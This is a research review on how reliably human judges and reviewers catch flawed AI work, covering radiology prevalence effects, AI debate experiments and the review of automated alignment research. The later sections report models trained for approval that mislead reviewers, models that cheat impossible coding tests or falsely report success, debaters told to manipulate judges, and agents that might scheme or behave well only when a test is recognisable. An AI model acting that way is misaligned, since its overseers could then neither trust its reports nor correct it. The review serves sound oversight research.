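Signal detection theory explains how a radiologist can miss more cancers without getting any worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. In this theory, the radiologist forms some level of suspicion from the image and recalls the woman if that level is above a threshold.

Suppose a reader's suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy women and 1.8 for women with cancer. The distance between the centres, called d′, measures how well the reader can tell the two groups apart. In this example, d′ stays at 1.8 and only the threshold moves.

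| Threshold | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 12% | 27% |
| 1.28 | 30% | 10% |

Raising the threshold for recall makes sense when cancers are rare. Among 1,000 women of whom 10 have cancer, the higher threshold misses about two more cancers but spares about 166 healthy women a recall. If 500 of the 1,000 had cancer, it would miss about 91 more cancers and spare only 84 healthy women a recall.

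The first row matches Evans and colleagues' laboratory results, and the second matches their miss rate in the clinic. But the radiologists in the clinic recalled 20% of the healthy women, not 10%. Taken at face value, this means they also became worse at telling the cases apart, with d′ falling from about 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 healthy cases, though, the true recall rate in the clinic could have been as low as 9%, so a change in threshold alone might still explain the results.

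In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, Gallas, Chen and colleagues ran a larger test. They gave groups of 20 radiologists sets of mammograms from a big clinical trial, with a different share of cancers in each set. Besides the two error rates, they calculated the AUC, the chance that a reader gives a random cancer a higher suspicion score than a random healthy case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. These are the results for digital mammograms, with the original trial in the first row.

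| Share of women with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (trial) | 43% | 9% | 0.78 |
| 11% | 32% | 39% | 0.70 |
| 27% | 28% | 41% | 0.72 |
| 46% | 25% | 47% | 0.71 |

Within the laboratory, the AUC barely changed while misses fell and recalls rose, as expected if the radiologists lowered their threshold for recalling a woman. Gallas and colleagues had told them about the mix of cases, so some may have adjusted their threshold deliberately. The jump between the trial and the laboratory may also have other causes. For example, the trial's radiologists could look at each woman's earlier mammograms.

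Gallas and colleagues also tried test sets in which almost all the healthy women's mammograms had looked suspicious in the trial. When 26% of the cases in such a set were cancers, the radiologists recalled 59% of the healthy women instead of 41%, but missed about the same share of cancers. A judge's false-rejection rate therefore depends on which sound items the organiser puts in the test, as well as how many.

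*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, found that people used a much stricter threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. The average shift reported is probably too large, because smaller studies found larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

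### Exceptions and attempts to reduce the effect

Some experiments have found no prevalence effect. In a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues, 14 radiologists read sets of chest images with five different rates of abnormalities, and their AUC didn't change. This doesn't contradict the other results, since moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC. But Miglioretti and colleagues report that when the researchers reanalysed the radiologists' confidence, it was higher in sets with fewer abnormalities, which doesn't fit a simple shift towards caution.

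Feedback seems to explain some of the exceptions. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. They describe studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the threshold moves the other way, and people start counting milder cases as examples of the rare category. Feedback probably makes this difference because, when it is constant, it teaches people how rare the targets are.

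Radiologists rarely get immediate feedback, and reviewers who see mostly sound AI work may get none. The problem may therefore be smaller for both groups than in the laboratory experiments. But radiologists know from long experience that cancers are rare, and that may be enough to produce the same shift.

Attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a project by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven changes, including pairing up searchers and forcing people to slow down. Only interrupting the work with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms, as a lower threshold would. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding targets unequally improved detection of rare ones, but rarity still affected detection more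 than reward did.

These remedies assume that the threshold is the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, asking people to be more suspicious won't do much for those who have stopped paying attention.

A screening programme can also tell its readers to recall more women. An earlier study led to advice that Dutch radiologists raise their recall rate from about 1% to about 2%. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) measured how changing the rate further would affect the number of cancers found. They had 21 radiologists score their suspicion during normal work, then followed the women for two years. Across 40,829 readings, individual radiologists recommended recall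 in 2.26% and caught 75% of the cancers. Recalling another 10 women per 1,000 would find only 0.29 more cancers, or about one for every 34 extra recalls. Recalling 10 fewer would miss 0.65 more, or about one for every 15 recalls avoided.

### Using a test with many flaws

These results support the earlier concern that a test with many flawed items may underestimate the miss rate in work where flaws are rare. Suppose a reviewer uses the lower threshold on a test where half the items are flawed, and misses 12% of them, but uses the higher threshold on a job where 1% of outputs are flawed, and misses 30%. In a batch of 10,000 outputs, the reviewer would miss 30 of the 100 flawed ones, rather than the 12 expected from the test.

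The correction formula from the first section fails here too. The reviewer approves 89.4% of the batch, and correcting this with the error rates from the test gives

(0.894 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.27 − 0.12) = 1.27

so the formula implies that 127% of the outputs are correct. An impossible answer at least warns the organiser that something has changed. With less extreme numbers, the answer could be wrong and still look reasonable.

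If only the threshold has moved, the organiser can partly correct for the shift. When almost all outputs are sound, nearly every rejection is a false one, so the overall rejection rate shows roughly where the threshold is now. This reviewer rejects 10.6% of the batch. Combined with the d′ of 1.8 from the test, that implies a miss rate of about 29%, close to the true 30%.

But this works only if the reviewer discriminates as well on real cases as on the test, which may not be true. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation, using the laboratory d′ and the 20% recall rate in the clinic, would predict that radiologists miss 17% of cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%. The adjustment would have accounted for only about a quarter of the difference between the miss rates in the test and the clinic.

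It is safer to hide known flaws in the real work, as Evans and colleagues did, and to add them slowly enough that flaws stay rare. They suggest that hospitals could use this routinely to check quality. This takes time, because if only 1% of items are flawed, a reviewer has to judge about 5,000 to meet 50 flawed ones. Even then, a miss rate of 30% would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

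## Human judges in AI debate experiments

Debate is meant for questions where nobody would discover the judge's mistakes, whereas hospitals eventually learn about many of a radiologist's mistakes. But to test whether a debate helps its judge, researchers have to know which side was right, so they run their experiments on tasks with known answers.

Many of these experiments follow a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The judge knows less about the subject than the AI system, and the AI system knows less than the experts. The judge stands in for a future overseer who can't check the AI's work. The judge answers with the AI's help, and the researchers score those answers against the experts'.

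Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. They normally assign it the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for, so a judge who always accepts its answer matches the AI's own accuracy, which can be hard to beat.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

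In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered exam and reading questions better than either the people or the model alone. The same year, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help judges answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had more success by letting the debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar setup, and human judges were up to 88% accurate.

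Debaters can quote from the hidden story, which the judge cannot see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debates without hidden texts, using AI judges, and found that the judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered the question directly.

Bowman's result may also have a less encouraging explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. (Hard questions may also just lead to longer conversations.) Someone who does this can outscore the model without being able to spot any of its mistakes. That advantage would disappear in a subject where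 the model knows everything the judge does.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

The largest recent study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each of the 507 participants picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence. In the basic version, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half of the participants in each version started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

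| What participants did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consulted a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered about a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
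| Voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Voted in groups, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The p-values are corrected for the number of tests. Debate clearly improved people's answers, but judges in the first row started well below chance. The percentages imply that there were 92 of these judges, so their final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be no better than guessing. The group with a single adviser ended 9 points lower, but that difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. The groups differ more clearly in how much they changed. Accuracy rose 16 points with debate and fell 2.5 points with a single adviser, although the debate group had more room to improve.

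Carro and colleagues calculated the votes afterwards from the answers of people who had read debates. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups of about three people. Weighting the votes by confidence made almost no difference, giving the right answer in 47 groups, compared with 45 for a simple majority. Most of the gain from voting probably follows from how majorities are calculated. Individual accuracy rose from about 47% to 61% between the two sets of participants whose answers went into the votes. A majority of three independent judges is right 46% of the time if each judge is right 47% of the time, and 66% of the time if each is right 61% of the time. Voting moved accuracy further from 50% in both directions, as Irving and Askell had predicted.

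The weights also differed from Cooke's because they came from people's confidence about the target question rather than an earlier test. Confidence was somewhat informative, since 74% of people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone. Raising the cutoff to 85% left only 28% of the verdicts and raised accuracy only to 75%.

Group discussion didn't make participants more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% of the time after discussing it for three to ten minutes.

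### Whether the benefit spreads to a related question

The judges in the third row of the table read a debate about one subtopic and then answered a question about another. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were about as accurate as those who answered the question they had read about, so Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate appears to transfer to related subtopics.

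The data don't establish this. The judges' 58.4% has an uncertainty range of 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Without the correction for multiple tests, a result at least this far from 50% would occur by chance about one time in seven. The similarity between the two groups is also weak evidence, since the true difference could be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

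Even a clear result would not show that judging skill or patterns of error carry over from one subject to another. A person who learns that supersonic airliners existed can use that fact to answer another question about them, but this doesn't make them a better judge of debates about surgery or show that they make the same kinds of errors there.

Each participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence their verdicts. This is a good way to measure a group's average accuracy, but it can't show how reliable any individual judge is, because a single wrong verdict could come from gullibility or bad luck. The known answers also have a weakness, since the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no subject experts checked them.

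### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics. Each judge completed several tasks, assessing specific claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles, for example, that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Over three rounds, the judges could question either two debaters or a single adviser, all played by GPT-4o. Each method had 448 sessions.

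| Judges | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Its advantage over a single adviser was 5 points for sceptics, which could easily be due to chance, and 15 points for mainstream judges, mostly because the adviser misled them. In the 76 sessions where a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptics in that position kept it 61% of the time.

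Sceptical and mainstream judges were almost equally accurate before they received any help. After a debate, the odds of a right answer were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptics, with an uncertainty range of 0.71 to 1.71. A questionnaire about people's general views would therefore have been a poor substitute for testing them on specific claims.

Debate also improved judges' confidence calibration. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they talked to a single adviser. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

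Participants who judged debates completed about nine each on average. At 70% accuracy, an individual's score on nine debates has a margin of error of 30 percentage points. A longer series could have measured each judge's persistent errors about COVID-19, but not whether those errors extended to other subjects. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

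### Judges who already know the AI's answer

An overseer will often see the AI's answer before checking it and know that the AI is usually right. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on this situation. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, which had answered three of their four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

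People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's answer. Participants who also read arguments for both answers before the conversation did no better overall, though they were more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong.

Each of the 192 people faced one wrong AI answer, and 72 ended up with the right answer, so the false-approval rate was about 62%. The overall accuracy implies a false-rejection rate of about 18%. The 72 successes overstate people's ability to catch mistakes. In 20 of them, the AI switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies.

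With error rates like these, Youden's J is only about 0.2, so the correction formula would be very sensitive to any change in them. If 75% of the AI's answers are right and the false-approval rate is 10 points higher on the target than on the test, the corrected estimate of the AI's accuracy would be about 13 points too high.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right on 75% of the questions, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online without AI. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. Average accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, people had become more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This still happened when the researchers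 paid a $15 bonus for each right answer on 45 of the questions.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and people may have trusted it more each time they confirmed one, which would make this a shared bias.

Seeing the AI's answer may also have made the judges' scores more alike. The standard deviation was 4 points without the list and 6 with it. If all the judges were equally good, luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 6 points on 48 questions. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answers also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%.

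Ten people are too few to be confident about this pattern, but if it holds, an organiser looking for unusually good judges should test them without showing them the AI's answer, even though that makes the test less like the real job. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 72 records of the two best performers' research. When the model imitated this research on new questions, it was no more accurate than when they asked it directly.

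### A supply of tasks with known flaws

Testing overseers in several subjects requires work with flaws that experts have already found. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections of such work, covering medicine, mathematics and science problems, graduate-level science questions, computer programs, and arguments about law, surgery and Lojban.

In the medical collection, the flaws are GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions, which the researchers selected so that GPT-4 answered 80% of the questions wrong. For the mathematics problems, GPT-4 inserted an error into a correct solution, and the researchers checked and revised the result. For the science questions, experts tried to make GPT-4's flawed solutions subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. For the programs, GPT-4 inserted a bug, and the researchers kept only programs that then failed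 their tests. For law, surgery and Lojban, the researchers asked AI models to defend both the right and the wrong answer to each question, and at least two experts then checked every sentence.

Checking the answers was difficult, particularly in medicine. Two clinicians answered each of the 319 exam questions, usually spending about half an hour per question. On 97 questions, neither chose the official answer. The researchers marked those questions as unreliable because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the answer key was wrong.

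They also measured how often experts accepted flawed items and refused correct ones.

| Items | Flawed items accepted | Correct items refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 56% | 8% |
| Computer programs | 2% | 1% |
| Sentences about law | 18% | 4% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 13% | 1% |
| Sentences about surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 10% | 9% |

The table shows how much a false-approval rate can depend on the material, but not how any one person's errors vary, because different experts judged each collection. Errors were by far the hardest to catch in the medical answers, which were also the only items in the table that came from GPT-4's attempts to answer correctly. Errors in the sentences were easier to catch, partly because the researchers had removed sentences on which reviewers disagreed.

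Experts could also reject an answer for the wrong reason. In medicine, they identified the error in only 34% of the flawed answers, according to an AI model that compared their explanations with another expert's. If judges only approve or reject answers, some lucky rejections will count as successes, so asking them to point to the flaw as well would help.

The project accidentally produced something like the radiologists' prevalence effect. The clinicians knew that GPT-4 had answered only 20% of the last 170 medical questions correctly. On those questions, one clinician, who answered every question, agreed with GPT-4 less often than before (58%, down from 69%) and with the official answers more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' answers hardly changed.

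Recchia and colleagues caution that inserted flaws are somewhat artificial and may differ from the mistakes of a deceptive AI system or one trained to win debates. They suggest making harder test items by training AI systems to produce errors that evade detection. Sandwiching also needs experts who know more than the AI, and fewer subjects now have them. The best models of early 2025 already matched or beat individual experts on several of the collections.

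### AI judges as substitutes

AI judges are much cheaper than people and can assess thousands of debates in many subjects, but they respond to debates differently. In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Most of these models already had the facts, whereas the human judges had much more to learn.

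Rahman and colleagues tried to imitate individual human judges by giving GPT-4o each judge's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, then having it judge the same debates. It agreed with the person 66% of the time, slightly less than the 68% for GPT-4o without a persona. People were right about 70% of the time and the personas 78%, so they would have agreed 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. The personas were therefore very little help in predicting which mistakes a person would make.

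Studies of AI judges also address somewhat different questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, mainly tested debate as a way to produce rewards for training AI systems, rather than to help human judges. Their results can guide the use of debate in training, but they don't provide error rates for human judges.

Studies of AI judges can still provide a good experimental design. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 AI judges how likely answers were to be correct in eight subjects, including mathematics, programming and summarising. They fitted a correction to each judge's confidence in one subject and tested it in another. These corrections did harm in 34% of the tests, while a simpler correction fitted to 16 answers from the new subject did harm in 9%.

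They also proved that no method can guarantee a good correction using known answers from one subject and only unmarked answers from another. Some pairs of subjects look identical until somebody marks the answers, and any correction will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on average in one of them. The theorem applies to human judges too, because it doesn't depend on what produces the confidence scores.

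### The experiment that is missing

Searches found no study that measured the same human judges' errors in several subjects and used them to predict those judges' errors in another. The closest is Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, in which 106 people answered questions in four subjects, but the published analysis doesn't report each judge's bias by subject. If the questions were evenly divided, each person saw only about three wrong AI answers per subject, far too few to measure that person's false-approval rate.

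There are some hints that an experiment like this could find something. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people who relied too much on AI advice kept doing so throughout the study. But the study used a single game-like task, and personality tests did little to identify these people in advance.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study in which Riedl and Weidmann found that people's ability to solve problems with AI is distinct from their ability to solve them alone. The benefit a person got from AI on problems the AI could solve by itself correlated at 0.80 (uncertainty range 0.53 to 0.96) with the benefit on problems it couldn't. This correlation gives some hope that results on easier tasks carry over to harder ones. The findings also suggest testing overseers with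 the same kind of AI help they will have at work, which conflicts with the earlier reason for hiding the AI's answer. An experiment could test overseers both with that help and with the answer hidden.

The missing experiment would have the same people judge debates in at least five subjects, such as surgery, contract law, physics, programming and Lojban. The researchers would know all the answers, and would keep the debate format and the share of flawed answers the same in every subject. They would calculate each judge's false-approval and false-rejection rates in all but one subject, and publish a prediction for the remaining subject before looking at its results. They could then repeat the analysis, leaving out a different subject each time.

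The researchers should compare the predictions based on each judge's record with a baseline that assigns every judge the average error rate from the other four subjects. Testing judges individually adds information beyond that average only if their records predict better than the baseline, and the size of the improvement shows how much weight a judge's record deserves. The researchers should also report how much the average error rate changed between those four subjects and the fifth.

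Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose, as in the illustration in the first section, that judges' general leniency has a standard deviation of 6 points and that the leniency specific to each judge and subject has a standard deviation of 8 points. If each judge sees 40 flawed answers per subject and accepts about 30% of them, chance adds a standard deviation of 7 points in each subject. A judge's average acceptance rate over four subjects would then correlate at about 0.36 with their measured rate in the fifth. With 100 judges, the uncertainty range for that correlation would typically be about 0.18 to 0.52.

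If each subject also had 40 correct answers, each judge would have to give 400 verdicts. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment took 20 minutes and cost $17.50 per question. At those rates, the verdicts would take 133 hours and cost $7,000 per judge, or $700,000 in total. Shorter tasks would cost less but would be less like the work that overseers find hard to check.

Adding judges would do little to help predict the bias they share, because each subject area provides only one observation of it. Five subject areas is a small sample, given that experts' false-approval rates in *FindTheFlaws* ranged from 2% to 56%. If money is short, it would be better to add subject areas and ask fewer questions in each. At least one held-out subject area should be clearly harder than the rest, because target tasks are usually harder too.

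## Reviewing AI research that cannot be checked directly

One leading plan for making very capable AI systems safe is to have AI agents do the safety research, with people reviewing it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine this plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. In their version, today's agents and human researchers study how to make the next generation of agents safe. They then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low, the developer deploys the new agent, which joins the research on its successor.

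Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, and argue that the research could still go badly wrong. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy too, but people do it well. They find it much harder to judge what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one, or how to combine dozens of papers that share assumptions. Agents trained on people's verdicts about such work will learn people's mistakes, and human reviewers will tend to miss those mistakes.

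Human research has this problem too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They had time to correct the mistake, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

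Errors in AI research may also be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training for approval favours mistakes that reviewers miss, and some AI mistakes may look nothing like human ones. Agents that share training data may make the same errors. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely, and some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding. Today's errors are often easy to catch. For example, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how common the harder-to-catch errors will be. They think carefully selecting and training judges would help, but probably not enough.

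### How training for approval changes the flaws

Suppose reviewers accept 90% of correct outputs, 10% of outputs with an obvious flaw and 70% of outputs with a subtle one. At first, half of a model's outputs are flawed, and a fifth of those have a subtle flaw. In each round of training, the model learns to reproduce the mix of outputs reviewers just approved.

| | Outputs that are flawed | Flaws that are subtle | False-approval rate |
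|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 22% |
| After one round | 20% | 64% | 48% |
| After two rounds | 12% | 92% | 65% |

The reviewers' skill doesn't change, but their false-approval rate triples because training has removed most of the flaws they could see. The model does improve, so approval training isn't purely harmful in this example. But an organiser who used the original false-approval rate of 22% to correct the final approval rate would conclude that 4% of outputs were flawed, when the true figure is 12%.

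Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect in two groups of reviewers. Thirty-five people judged a model's answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes per question, and ten computing students judged programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, the training rewarded answers that a reward model predicted people would approve. For the programs, it rewarded passing two simple tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

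| Task and source of the reward | False-approval rate before | After | Reviewers who made more errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Lack of effort can't explain it either, since reviewers spent at least as long on the trained model's work. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed, a worse result than in the invented example. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the reviewers' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness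 instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

The study used small models that are now old, and only ten students. Reviewers with a week per item might also do much better. Still, it is direct evidence that a false-approval rate can go out of date when the model changes. If half of the programs were wrong and reviewers rejected 20% of the correct ones, correcting the trained model's approval rate with the old false-approval rate of 29.6% would overstate the share of correct programs by 18 percentage points. Selecting reviewers might still work if the best ones before the model's training were still the best afterwards, but we can't tell from average rates whether they were.

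Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on models trained for approval. People may not fail in the same way as this method, but the result is a reason to doubt that deliberately inserted flaws, like many of those in *FindTheFlaws*, are a good substitute in test items for flaws that survive approval training.

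A newer experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used models that had been told to manipulate their judges. Each of 369 people read one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring, which exploits people's attachment to what they hear first. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which tactics worked best.

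Only 30% of participants could identify the manipulative side. Those who did were less likely to have chosen it (48%, against 63% for the others), but they answered this question after giving their verdict, and people may be more willing to find fault with a side they have already rejected. Judges were right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%, against 41% when it spoke second). That comparison is weak because each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so some stories may have been easier than others.

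The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues showed people only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none in the opposite direction. But a model trained to win debates would go through a similar selection for much longer. The experiment shows that human judges have weaknesses that such training could exploit, but not how quickly a model would find them.

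### Unfamiliar mistakes and shared assumptions

Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that designs a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. The model taking the test could see the name and behave well. A reviewer who noticed the problem could easily fix it, but reviewers may never think to look at file names.

Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the mistakes that human researchers make, and 30% of the mistakes in agents' work are of kinds that humans don't make. The reviewers' false-approval rate could be from 7% to 37%, depending on whether they catch all of the unfamiliar mistakes or none. Testing them on more human mistakes would not narrow that range.

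Reviewers can also judge every paper correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent is scheming, and ten papers each test it. Each paper has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the agent is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. If all ten are reassuring and their errors are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But if there is also a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would make every result reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming, the chance that it is scheming falls only to about 12%.

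Error rates for single papers cannot reveal dependencies between papers. Bowkis and colleagues add that some dependencies appear only when three or more papers are considered together. Asking an agent to pick a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but reviewers would have to trust the agent's choice.

### Juries and blind spots

In his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, the cognitive scientist Voudouris (2026) proposed having juries judge AI debates, which could limit the effect of one judge's mistakes. He warned that debaters can steer arguments towards judges' blind spots, and that a jury can make errors worse if its members share a bias.

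Suppose a jury of 11 decides by majority. Each juror is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% on blind-spot questions, and the jurors' errors are independent within each kind.

| Share of debates about blind spots | Accuracy of one juror | Accuracy of the jury |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 53% |
| 100% | 30% | 8% |

An organiser who tested this jury on a mix of debates with few blind spots would be very pleased with it. But once the debaters had learned to steer half of their debates into blind spots, a single juror would do slightly better than the jury.

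Voting also helps less when judges tend to make errors on the same items. According to *SLMJury* (2026), if each of K judges has error rate e and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

With a correlation of 0.3, twelve judges are worth about 2.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

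AI judges' errors are often correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 in juries built from one family of models and at least 0.94 in juries built from another. Mixing families did not make the errors independent. In *SLMJury*, the best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one AI judge was confidently wrong, and a jury of three others gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them.

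People with different training may share fewer errors than AI models do. An organiser can check this by giving potential jurors the same known-answer tasks, and can then choose people who miss different flaws. This is a better use of the tests than picking the 12 highest scorers, who may all miss the same flaws. But jurors who miss different flaws in medicine may miss the same ones in safety research, so this selection also assumes that test results carry over from one field to another.

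Geoffrey Irving's 2025 proposal for UK AISI instead changes the debate so that the right side can win despite some errors by the judges. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob can mark questions that he thinks human judges get wrong, up to a small, fixed share of all questions, and replace the judges' answers with any he likes. Alice wins only if her argument survives errors on that share. To check that Bob stays within his limit, developers can draw sample questions and ask a frozen copy of him which ones he would mark.

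A reader of the proposal pointed out that the questions that bear on any one debate may be a tiny fraction of all questions. Bob could then overturn every answer Alice needs without exceeding his limit, and she would lose even when she was right. Counting only the questions that come up in actual debates might help, but developers would still need to know how often people get those wrong.

### Two substitutes for the real task

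Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying these problems on two kinds of task with known answers. One is work that experts can check but non-experts can't, like the material in *FindTheFlaws*. Debate experiments use this design, called sandwiching. Such work is the most practical source of test items because researchers can use the current model's own work in any subject with enough experts.

The weakness of calibrating overseers on tasks with known answers is that the experts who write the answer key can be wrong. If a flaw fools them too, they will mark the item as correct, so the test leaves out the errors most like those in the target task. The test also differs from the target task because non-experts could learn what they are missing from a textbook, which safety researchers cannot do when reviewing an agent that knows more than anyone.

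The other substitute is research that people have finished but the model has never seen. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. An organiser could test overseers this way by giving the agents' papers to reviewers who don't know the original findings and counting how many papers they approve.

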